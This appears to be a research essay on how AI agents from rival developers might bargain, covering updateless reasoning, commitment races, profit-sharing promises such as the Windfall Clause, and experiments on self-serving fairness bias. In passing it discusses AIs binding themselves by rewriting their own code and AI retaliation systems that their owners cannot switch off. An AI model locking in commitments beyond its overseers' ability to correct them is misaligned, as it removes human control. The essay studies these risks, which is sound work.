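Priors matter in the original puzzle too. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let *n* be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *n*), and refusing has an expected value of $10,000*n*, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent uses the value of *n* that it started with, even after it meets Omega.

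In a puzzle the odds can be given, but a real agent has to decide how much of its knowledge to set aside. If the leading developer trains an agent on records of the company's past negotiations, the agent may never have thought the odds were even. It could still reason as though they were, but it would then be following a standard of fairness that somebody chose for it, because no earlier version of the agent would have chosen to reason that way out of self-interest.

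Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* shows how hard it is to say how far updateless reasoning should go. In its thought experiment, an agent that cares only about paperclips controls a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Omega gave it control because the millionth digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, an agent that cares only about staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that before either agent knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand control to the other. Each would have exchanged an even chance of 10¹⁰ of the items it values for an even chance of 10²⁰.

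Dai asks whether the paperclip agent, if it should accept, should also honor the deals it would have made before it knew the first digit of π, or before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. One respondent thought the paperclip agent should keep control because the staples agent had nothing left to offer, but later admitted being unsure how to think about such decisions.

Dai compares this to two people who are building an AI together and must decide how much weight it should give each person's goals. They could fix the weights now, as the timing argument recommends, although the weights will probably look wrong once they know what the AI can do. They could have the AI calculate the weights later using a bargaining solution. Or they could bargain as though they knew even less than they do. Dai leaves the choice open. Developers' uncertainty about cooperation rules is often of this kind, because they have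 much of the information needed to work out whom a rule favors but haven't done the calculation.

### Planning how to respond to new information

Agents usually do better if they can respond to what they learn, but a counterpart can exploit a predictable response. If an agent will accept any firm demand to save a deal, others have a reason to make firm demands. The agent must therefore decide in advance which information should affect its behavior. The right decision depends on how it expects others to act, so agents with different priors will decide differently.

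Greater intelligence doesn't clearly solve this problem. Most tasks get easier as an agent becomes more capable, but predicting a rival may not, because the rival may be getting more capable too. Better reasoning could help both sides find agreements, but also new ways for each to take a little more.

Updateless agents need not avoid information. They can learn everything and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted, so information does no harm by those earlier selves' standards. But they have to choose their responses using their original beliefs. Suppose two agents start out confident that most counterparts give in to firm demands. The best policy for each may be to stay firm even against a counterpart that seems equally firm, since giving in would encourage others to copy that firmness. When the two meet, each quickly learns that the other will not give in, but neither changes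 course.

An agent can reduce the damage by sometimes refusing excessive demands. If it considers an even split of $10 fair, it can accept a demand for $6 slightly less often than five times in six. Anyone who demands $6 then averages less than $5 and would do better to ask for the fair amount. In the ten-unit example, a capped agent that considers the Nash division fair could accept a demand for 7.14 units slightly less than 84 percent of the time, so that the uncapped agent averages less than 6 units.

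This works well against a counterpart that is only testing whether it can get more. A counterpart that sincerely follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule may keep demanding 7.14. About 16 percent of their deals will then fail, and together they will average 8.4 units instead of 10. That is much better than never reaching a deal, but a common rule would avoid the loss entirely.

### Commitment races

Because firmness is an advantage, an agent has a reason to bind itself before its counterpart does. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. By the same reasoning, any agent that looks only at the consequences of its options, and ignores how those options came about, makes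 threats that it expects to work and gives in to threats that it believes.

The outcome of such a race depends on who learns of whose commitment, and this need not follow the order in which the agents committed. An agent that can predict its counterpart may give in to a commitment that the counterpart hasn't yet made. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Agents therefore have a reason to become updateless quickly, before thinking carefully about the policies they are fixing.

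In the ten-unit example, an agent that binds itself first has no reason to settle for the share either rule would give it. The uncapped agent can demand nearly all 10 units if it binds itself first and the capped agent sees this, because the capped agent prefers a tiny share to nothing. If the capped agent binds itself first, it can demand 4 units, the most it can use. If each binds itself before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to almost 14 units and both get nothing.

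Agents can also end up in conflict when both mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash share, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky share. They meet years later and go to war. He does not think such disasters are the default outcome, but he doubts that intelligent agents would always foresee them, because in a race to commit first, they can gain by committing before they have finished thinking. AIs might also bind themselves more firmly than people can, by changing their own code. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

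A developer that takes the timing argument to mean only that it should act early could start a commitment race. The argument recommends a joint agreement, in which the developers choose one rule for both sides so that their agents' demands are compatible. The agreement takes effect only if everyone signs. In a race, each developer chooses its own agent's demands and hopes that the others will adapt. It doesn't wait for their consent, because a commitment that did would put no pressure on them to adapt.

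Not knowing their positions helps developers accept a joint rule, but they are more likely to make conflicting demands when they don't know what a rival has already committed to.

A developer that announces its agents will follow the Nash rule may be making a proposal or a one-sided commitment. The announcement is a proposal if the developer is willing to drop the rule unless others join, and a one-sided commitment if it will keep the rule whatever they do. Such a commitment can still produce a common rule if the others see it in time and follow, but the developer that moved first has then chosen the rule for everyone.

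### Possibilities the agent never considered

An agent that fixes its policy early may misjudge the probability of some possibilities and fail to think of others. It might not know, for example, that some agents hold a particular idea of fairness. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version of Chicken to examine what the agent should do when it finds out.

Alice plays against an opponent that moves first but can predict exactly how she will respond. She loses 10 if both dare and crash, loses 1 if the opponent dares and she swerves, and loses nothing if the opponent swerves and she dares. Ordinary opponents swerve if they predict she will dare regardless, and dare if they predict she will swerve. Reckless opponents always dare, and Alice faces one with probability *p*. If her policy is always to dare, she crashes only into reckless opponents, so her expected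 payoff is −10*p*. If her policy is to swerve whenever the opponent dares, both kinds dare and she gets −1. She should therefore swerve if *p* is greater than 1/10.

| Chance of a reckless opponent | Alice always dares | Alice swerves when the opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 |

Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that an opponent could be reckless. She plans to dare and expects every opponent to foresee this and swerve. Instead, the opponent dares, and she realizes it may be reckless. A closed-minded updateless agent would carry out the original plan. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under that corrected prior. If Alice decides she should have put *p* at 1/2, she swerves.

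An ordinary opponent can exploit this by daring too, because it predicts that Alice will then think of reckless opponents and swerve. Alice loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Being willing to reconsider leaves her 1 worse off against ordinary opponents and 9 better off against reckless ones, and the two effects balance when *p* is 1/10.

Macé and colleagues also define an agent that reconsiders only when nobody can exploit it for doing so. In this game, that agent keeps daring, even though it now believes swerving would have been the better policy. They show that no version of open-mindedness can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that looks best under the corrected prior. They would accept some exploitation, which is sensible when a crash is ten times as bad as swerving. If it were only twice as bad, Alice should swerve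 only if she thought more than half of all opponents were reckless.

A capped agent in the ten-unit example could face the same choice. Suppose it plans to insist on its Nash share of 4 units and has never considered that a counterpart might follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and refuse to compromise. Let *q* be the chance of meeting such a counterpart. With square-root valuations, insisting is worth 2(1 − *q*). Yielding is worth 1.69 against either kind of counterpart, because flexible ones would foresee it and also demand 7.14 units. The agent should yield if *q* is greater than about 0.15.

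Probability theory offers little help in choosing *q*. Under one proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, discovering a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones, but this doesn't determine how likely the new one is. Two open-minded agents could therefore discover the same possibility and still choose different policies.

Developers could prevent some of these surprises by telling one another which ideas of fairness their agents use, even if they never agreed on a common rule. An agent that knew the possibilities in advance would not have to invent a probability during a negotiation. But a developer that disclosed its agents' rule might also be trying to win a commitment race, so rivals would want to know whether it was still willing to change the rule.

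### Partial commitments

An agent can also bind itself in some respects and leave the rest until it knows more. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides bargaining between two AI agents into two periods. The later period begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The agents use these programs to work out their demands and what they will do if they fail to agree, and they tell each other the results. In the earlier period, an agent can commit to limits on its program, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

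In the model, deciding to follow updateless decision theory is another commitment, so updateless reasoning can't entirely remove the problem of timing. An agent or its developer has to adopt it at some point, and others have to be able to see that this has happened.

In a follow-up essay, *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why an agent might avoid looking at the other's program before choosing its own, even though looking could help it choose compatible demands and avoid conflict. Suppose Alice registers her program on a server that Bob can read. She can include a clause that demands more if Bob looked before choosing his own program, because someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt. Bob may then prefer to choose without looking and risk a conflict. If he instead writes a program that lowers its demands whenever the two sides' demands conflict, Alice has a similar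 reason to demand more from it.

Bob faces the same difficulty if he is updateless, because he must decide in advance whether to act on what he might see. He also can't assume that Alice will choose as he does just because both follow the same decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that they may still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. The assumption that the two agents would end up with the same policy, which led them to the Nash rule, is therefore safest when the agents are near copies, which is less likely if they come from rival developers.

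The renegotiating programs described earlier avoid the weakness of a program that just backs down. They change their behavior only if the counterpart would have made the same demands of a program that doesn't renegotiate, so a counterpart that demands more from a renegotiator loses the benefit of renegotiation. They also don't require the two sides to share an idea of fairness. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, leaves the best time to commit to such arrangements as a question for further work.

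DiGiovanni's examples of partial commitments include training a successor to follow a particular decision theory and writing strong norms of impartiality into a model spec that others can audit. A model spec describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. Developers could take either step long before their agents negotiate over anything important, but DiGiovanni's model covers only the agents' choices. It also leaves out reputation, private information and negotiations among more than two parties, all of which would matter to commercial developers.

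A norm of impartiality would bar developers from telling their agents simply to favor their own side. It would not determine whether agents should use the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because both treat identical parties identically. Developers could determine this with a more specific instruction, such as telling each agent to judge a rule as though the agent were equally likely to be either party. With square-root valuations, agents following that instruction would choose the Nash rule.

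### What developers would still have to settle early

With updateless agents, developers could avoid having to agree early on each particular rule. Suppose developers have agreed on even odds and square-root valuations, and someone later invents the faster rule that Harsanyi's chooser preferred to Nash. The new rule gives the uncapped agent 9 units and the capped agent 3. By then the agents know which of them is capped, but both will still adopt the rule because it is better at even odds, even though the capped agent loses a unit. The developers don't need to have thought of the rule in advance or to negotiate again.

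But developers would still have to agree on the prior, which is much the same as agreeing on a rule. A developer that already expects its agents to be uncapped can work out that even odds lead to the Nash rule, while a prior of 0.7 on its own agents leads those agents to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. It would then argue for 0.7, or build agents that update in the ordinary way. Developers would face the same problem in agreeing on how agents should value gains, since agents that care only about expected money would be indifferent between the two rules at even odds.

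The timing argument therefore still applies to deciding to build updateless agents and choosing their prior. Developers would have to do both while they all still considered even odds reasonable, and in a form that rivals could verify. Their agents could then learn their positions without changing how they judged the rules.

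## Whether an early agreement lasts once positions are known

An ordinary developer will stop judging a rule by how good it looked before deployment. Once it learns that its agents have no cap, it knows how much it loses under the Nash rule and may want to abandon the agreement. Whether it gains by doing so depends on what the developers agreed. A cooperation rule specifies the demands both agents should make, and an agent that departs from it alone usually gets nothing. But if the developers promised to share a prize, the winner can break the promise and keep everything.

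If the developers in the ten-unit example have agreed on the Nash rule, an uncapped agent that demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 7.14 units gets zero instead of 6. Torges's article for the Center on Long-Term Risk cites the political scientist Duncan Snidal for the general point that nobody can free-ride on an agreement of this kind, so nobody has to monitor or enforce it. If the developers had instead promised that whichever of them came to dominate the market would give half its profits to the other, a winner that earned 10,000 units would gain 5,000 by breaking the promise, and the loser might have no way to respond.

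A cooperation rule is self-enforcing only in the choice of formula. Agents can still lie about their caps and outside offers, so developers would need some way to check these claims.

### Holding out for the other rule

Agents that meet repeatedly have another way to overturn a rule. The uncapped agent can refuse to deal on the agreed terms, and get nothing, until its rival switches. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received in the next round. Keeping to the Nash rule forever is worth 6/(1 − *d*). Getting nothing for *k* rounds and 7.14 in every later round is worth *d*^*k* × 7.14/(1 − *d*). Refusing is therefore worth more if *d*^*k* is greater than 6/7.14, or about 0.84. With a discount factor of 0.95, that requires the rival to give in within three rounds.

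The rival makes a similar calculation. It can give in at once and get 2.86 units per round, or accept zero for *k* rounds in the hope of getting its 4 units back. Holding out is worthwhile if *d*^*k* is greater than 2.86/4, or about 0.71.

| Discount factor | Most rounds the uncapped agent would refuse | Most rounds the capped agent would endure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 6 |
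| 0.99 | 17 | 33 |

The capped agent can hold out about twice as long because the disputed 1.14 units are a larger part of its income. An uncapped agent facing an equally patient rival that knows this should not expect to win. If the developers had agreed on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead, the capped agent would have a reason to hold out, and it could outlast its rival. The Nash rule is therefore more likely to last in this example.

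A developer may still gamble that a rival is impatient or badly informed. With a discount factor of 0.95, refusing for one round and then backing down if necessary is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 28 percent. The gamble is less attractive if several rivals follow the same rule, since the developer may lose its deals with all of them until most have switched.

Whether an agent gains by holding out depends on how long the refusal lasts. The number of rounds matters little, because software can negotiate thousands of times a day. If a unit next year is worth 0.9 units today, an agent gains by holding out only if its rival gives in within about 20 months.

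### Why a long future cuts both ways

International relations scholars commonly argue that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because each has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first settle which agreement to enforce, and that the same expectation makes this harder. In his model, two states hold out for different deals until one concedes. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can cheat for a while before the other notices.

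Suppose cooperation yields 1 unit a year and a state's share is *z*. It gets *a* units a year while it cheats unnoticed and loses *c* units a year once neither side cooperates. If *r* is the discount rate and *L* is the time it takes to detect cheating, the state will keep the agreement when

*rL* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

If *a* is 2, *c* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10 percent, an even deal holds if cheating is detected within 5.1 years. A deal that gives one state only a fifth of the benefits holds if cheating is detected within 3.3 years, because that state has less to lose by cheating. At a discount rate of 5 percent, both limits double.

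Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining that comes first. The better deal pays off for longer, and conceding today is hardly better than conceding tomorrow. Let *D* be the difference between the two deals as a fraction of the total benefit, and let *c₁* and *c₂* be the states' yearly losses without an agreement. In the equilibria with the longest standoffs, the average delay is

*D*/[*r*(1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − *D*)].

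The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules differ by 1.14 units in 10, so *D* is 0.114. If the developers lose nothing but deals by failing to agree, they take about 15 months on average to settle on a rule at a discount rate of 10 percent, and about 31 months at 5 percent. The loss in present value is the same in both cases, about 11 percent of the total, because more patient parties care less about each month of delay. But agents go without a common rule for longer when the parties are more patient, which matters if one failed negotiation could be disastrous.

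Fearon also finds that states settle faster when the benefits of an agreement will soon run out. The case for durable constitutional rules holds that people accept a fair rule more readily if it will last, but it assumes they can't tell which rule will favor them later, while Fearon assumes the parties already know. A longer term makes a developer more impartial if it is uncertain in this way, but if it already knows, a longer term just makes its favorite rule more valuable. Developers that agree early can therefore choose a long-lasting rule with little dispute, while developers that wait may have to settle for a short-lived one.

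The model allows only two possible deals, which makes long standoffs more likely. When parties can propose any division and know how much delay would hurt each other, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Delays can still occur when parties don't know this about each other, because holding out is a way to prove that one can withstand the delay. Developers can't easily compromise between two formulas, but side payments could have the same effect.

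Studies of negotiations suggest that enforcement is the smaller problem. One study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit, for example, found little evidence that fear of broken promises had hampered the talks. Fearon warns that such cases are a biased sample, since states seldom bargain seriously over agreements they don't expect to be able to enforce. These studies may therefore leave out the promises that are hardest to enforce.

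### Sharing without enforcement

People sometimes keep promises to share when nobody can force them to. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) models two people whose incomes vary but always add up to the same total. The richer one helps the poorer one because she expects to be poor again, and would get no help then if she refused to give it now. The promise holds if the future insurance is worth more to her than the money she would keep by refusing.

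The earlier example of A and B shows that whether an agreement lasts depends on how often fortunes change. Suppose that each year one party receives 100 units and the other 25, and that each party's utility is the square root of its resources. They promise to share equally, and one broken promise ends the sharing for good. The richer party gains 2.09 in utility this year by keeping its 100 units. If fortunes are equally likely to stay the same or reverse each year, it also loses the insurance that sharing provides, which lowers its utility by an average of 0.41 in every later year. It therefore keeps the promise if its discount factor is at least 0.84. If fortunes reverse less often, it has to be more patient to keep the promise.

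| Chance that fortunes reverse each year | Lowest discount factor at which equal sharing lasts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.963 |
| 1% | 0.996 |
| 0% | None |

A party that expects to stay rich for a century on average needs almost perfect patience to go on sharing, and one that expects to stay rich forever has no selfish reason to share. This is a serious problem in the contest between two powers that Forethought describes. An early deal is most valuable there because the winner takes nearly everything for good, but that permanence also removes the winner's selfish reason to keep its word.

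Smaller promises are more likely to last. If A and B promise to hand over only 10 units instead of 37.5, and their fortunes are equally likely to reverse or stay the same, the promise holds at a discount factor of 0.72. *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that people who make the best use of such promises eventually share fully if they are patient enough, and otherwise only ever share in part.

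Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) derived the best partial arrangement in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*. When a household would otherwise leave, the others improve its terms just enough to keep it in. In their example, each of two households has a one-in-ten chance every year of losing half its income. No sharing is possible if the households' discount factor is below 0.855, and full sharing is possible only above 0.965. Between those values, help resembles an informal loan. A household helped after a bad year gives something back in later years, until either household has another bad year and the old debt is forgotten.

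They tested the model on six years of data from 106 households in three Indian villages. It predicted consumption better than a model of full sharing did, and it explained how a household's consumption responds to changes in its income. It explained differences between households less well, since the wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted. Villagers can also see one another's harvests and shame people who refuse to help, which might be harder for developers to do.

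Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, found that frequent turnover of power supports more sharing in a model where whichever political group holds power divides what everyone has produced. Under a full compromise, a group gets the same amount in or out of office, so staying in power longer doesn't make the compromise more valuable to it. But staying longer does make breaking the compromise more profitable, because the group can keep taking for longer. For developers, a promise to share profits is safer in a market where the lead changes often than in one where the first winner stays ahead.

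### Ways to bind the winner

Forethought considers how the United States and China could keep a promise to share future resources when no court can enforce it. One proposal is for both to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to take everything. Each would answer small violations with limited retaliation. Of the remedies, this one follows most directly from the theory of sharing without enforcement, because it tries to prevent a lasting imbalance instead of relying on the winner to keep its word. It requires that each side can see what the other has and that no single violation is decisive. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to let each side monitor the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped keep any single violation from being decisive by limiting defenses, so that each side remained vulnerable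 to the other. Advanced AI may be harder to monitor than missiles, and a side that secretly developed the decisive technology could abandon the arrangement before its rival noticed.

The two powers could also make a shorter agreement that divides only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, then negotiate again near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a badly designed deal, but a side that is stronger when talks resume will demand better terms, which removes much of the insurance. Forethought warns that both sides may anticipate this and race for the stronger position as the expiry date approaches, and that the original deal may then collapse.

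A fixed end date can ruin a sharing promise even without such a race. If A and B promise to share for exactly ten years, whoever is richer in the tenth year has no future help to lose and keeps its 100 units. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to share in the ninth year, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This is less of a danger if nobody knows exactly when the arrangement will end, or if breaking the promise carries a direct penalty, as Ligon and colleagues assume.

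A cooperation rule does not unravel in this way, because an agent that departs from it alone gets zero in the last dispute, just as in the first. When the rule expires, however, the developers must choose a new one with full knowledge of whom it favors. They could reduce this problem by keeping the old rule in force until everyone accepts a replacement, but the developer favored by the old rule could then block any change.

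Another remedy is for each side to use AI systems to bind itself to the deal. It could authorize the systems to retaliate in proportion to any violation, even after retaliation had stopped serving its interests, or to damage its own assets if it broke the deal. A winner whose incentives had changed would still be bound only if it couldn't switch its system off. The other side would also need to verify what the system did, which might be as hard as monitoring the original promise. And a party could use the same methods to bind itself just as firmly to an excessive demand, which is how a commitment race begins.

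The last group of remedies would take enforcement away from the individual parties. The parties could jointly build an armed force controlled by AI systems that enforce the deal, or merge so many of their functions that neither could easily act alone, as European countries gradually did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. A force strong enough to discipline a great power would be worth capturing, so the first proposal depends on AI controllers that neither side can corrupt. Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the parties could combine them.

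Courts can enforce contracts between companies, which gives developers an advantage over states. But courts in most common-law countries generally will not enforce a sale of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. A developer's promise to share profits from future AI would need careful drafting to avoid a similar problem.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal for such a promise. An AI company would commit to donating part of any enormous profits for the benefit of humanity, before it had any serious prospect of earning them. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If it made $5 trillion in profit in a year when gross world product was $268 trillion,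 it would owe about $488 billion.

The promise is cheap to make early because the company will probably never have to pay. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning such profits from 2060 onward, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (Their stated discount rate of 10 percent would give about $1 billion.) They argue that American law would allow the commitment because courts judge such decisions by what was reasonable when they were made. For example, the stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 were acceptable pay at the time, even though they eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

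Signing the Windfall Clause may cost a company little, but a winner would owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year and have a strong incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about accounting tricks, contractual loopholes and outright refusal. They think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some evasion, but that the clause can't by itself restrain a company determined to ignore the law.

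*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines when companies would join a windfall clause and whether they would stay. It adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. A company that must donate its prize gains less by beating its rivals, so it takes fewer risks to win. The main example has two companies, capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, and enmity of 0.5. Before they know their capabilities, both companies do better with a clause that donates the entire prize, provided they value a donated prize at least about 60 percent as much as one they win and keep. That is a demanding condition for a commercial company, though it is easier to meet when the race is more dangerous.

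The paper concludes that companies rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. If a leader's AI would otherwise carry some risk of disaster, and the leader values donated money at least half as much as money it keeps, some version of the clause is always better for it than none. For example, a leader that faces a 50% risk of disaster and values donations half as much as money it keeps could become fully safe by pledging two-thirds of the prize, which would raise its expected payoff from 50% to 67% of the prize. But this shows only that the leader would accept some clause, which may be much weaker than the one it signed.

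In the main example, a leader that values the donation at 60 percent of the prize gets a payoff of 0.6 under a clause that donates everything. Without the clause, its payoff equals its chance of avoiding disaster, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead is greater than 0.3, so it would prefer no clause in about 72 percent of races. This falls to 16 percent when the race is more dangerous, with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1. The early clause is therefore more secure the closer the companies are in capability and the more they fear disaster.

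Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so none of them falls behind by signing alone. They also assume that the winner pays, though they acknowledge that a company with such profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their calculations cover only the decision to stay in the agreement during the race. After the race, the winner has already benefited from its rivals' caution, and paying only costs it money.

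## Laboratory experiments on choosing rules without knowing one's position

Most of the models so far assume that a party that knows its position sees the situation accurately and prefers the rule that benefits it more. In experiments, people often also come to believe that the rule that favors them is the fair one, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

*Behind the veil of ignorance* (Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2011) describes an early experiment by the psychologist van Avermaet, who asked people to fill out questionnaires and then gave them money to divide with someone else who had also filled out questionnaires. People kept about two-thirds of the money if the other person had worked half as long and finished half as many, but they kept half if the other person had worked twice as long and finished twice as many. When one person had worked longer and the other had finished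 more, people kept more than half whichever one they were. They measured a fair wage by time or by output, depending on which helped them. A developer that can defend either the Nash rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can likewise choose the one that favors it.

Not knowing one's position might therefore make agreement easier by preventing this bias from forming. Experimenters have looked for an effect on which rules people choose, how often they agree, and whether they keep to a rule once they know how it disadvantages them. One effect can occur without the others. Someone who doesn't know her position may choose a fairer rule and still disagree with others about it, or she may agree readily and back out later.

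### Learning one's role before or after reading the case

The closest test of timing is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Public policy and law students played the two sides of a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they failed, the plaintiff received $30,560, the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same documents. The students didn't know this amount. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. The students earned one real dollar for every $10,000 in the game.

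One group learned their roles before reading the documents. The other group learned their roles only after reading the documents, guessing the judge's award and writing down what they considered a fair settlement. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that pairs who learned their roles first were more likely to end up before the judge and took longer to settle. Plaintiffs in that group named a higher fair settlement than defendants did. They also expected a higher award, even though a guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus. The other side never saw these guesses, so the students had no strategic reason to exaggerate.

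A 1993 experiment with the same case, described by Stark and Milyavsky (2019) in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, indicates how large the bias can be. All 160 students knew their roles from the start. Plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Pairs whose estimates were further apart negotiated longer and were more likely to fail to settle. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found the same pattern in a bargaining task where failure to settle led to a strike that was costly for both sides. Pairs with more biased views of fairness had longer strikes.

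The 1995 experiment tested whether people negotiate better if they form a view of the case before learning their roles. Both groups knew their roles by the time they negotiated, so it did not test whether people agree more readily while they are still ignorant of them. The students were also settling a single dispute, whereas developers would be choosing a rule for many. Even if developers can't reach an agreement early, they could study the possible rules and write down which they consider fair before product launches reveal whose agents are stronger. Those judgments might restrain them in later talks.

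It is uncertain how much the order matters. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they learned their roles first, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis that took the new data into account favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, and found that the students' self-serving weighting of the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference in settlements. Their result supports the original explanation more than the original estimate of the effect's size.

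There may also be a remedy for self-serving bias in people who already know their roles. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the lawsuit to 98 MBA students, whose results counted toward their grades in a negotiation class. After reading the case, the students in some pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own side.

| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
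|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only ten negotiations failed, nine without the list and one with it, so the true difference in failure rates could be considerably smaller. In earlier experiments, simply telling people about the bias made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

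A developer whose agents have no cap could similarly write out the best case for the Nash rule before negotiating. But there is weaker evidence that this remedy reduces bias in judgments of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the lawsuit to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but the bias in their views of a fair settlement persisted. Better forecasts would help developers agree on who is likely to have the cap, but the developers would still have to agree on what a capped agent deserves.

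### Sharing the cost of climate action

Americans and Chinese might disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions because they have different ideas of fairness, or because each group favors its own country. To separate these explanations, Kriss and colleagues surveyed 332 American students at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University in Beijing. Each American student received $5 and each Chinese student 15 yuan, whatever they answered.

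The students used a slider to divide a cost between a richer party whose income was growing slowly and a poorer one whose income was growing fast. For some students, the parties were the United States and China, which had to cut emissions. For others, the parties had the same incomes and growth rates but were two unnamed countries that had to build a dam, or two farmers who had to divert a stream. The table shows the average share of the cost that each group assigned to China or its equivalent. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen American and a randomly chosen Chinese student gave answers that both could accept without a concession.

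| Scenario | American students | Chinese students | Compatible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% | About 27% |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% | About 48% |
| Farmer A and Farmer B | 37.9% | 34.8% | About 44% |

When the countries were unnamed, the difference between the two groups nearly vanished, so different national ideas of fairness can't explain it. Americans who described themselves as very patriotic also assigned China about 13 percentage points more than other Americans did, but only when the countries were named.

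Even with the country names hidden, about half of the pairs were incompatible, because students within each country still disagreed with one another. Kriss and colleagues divide agreement by 50 percent, the most that two groups with identical spreads of opinion could reach, so 48 percent agreement becomes an index of 0.95. The students did not negotiate, so some of the incompatible pairs might have reached a compromise if they had.

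The students who saw the disguised versions thought they were judging a dispute between strangers, so they had no position of their own in it. A developer choosing a cooperation rule knows that it will be one of the parties, even if it doesn't know which rule will favor it. The survey is therefore better evidence for having outsiders draft the rules than for having developers agree early. The disguised scenarios also changed the problem from climate change to flooding, which may account for some of the difference.

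### Groups that had to agree

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, asked groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own incomes. Rawls had predicted that people in this situation would agree unanimously and would choose to make the worst-off person's income as high as possible.

Most groups agreed on a different principle. They chose to make average income as high as possible, provided that nobody fell below a minimum. Groups of Polish students later made the same choice in the same experiment.

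Developers who agreed on this principle would still have to set the minimum. In the ten-unit example, the Nash rule gives the two agents 6 and 4 units, while the faster rule that Harsanyi's chooser preferred gives them 9 and 3. The principle selects the faster rule if the minimum is 3 units, because that rule has the higher average, but it selects the Nash rule if the minimum is 3.5. A developer that expected to have uncapped agents would argue for the lower minimum.

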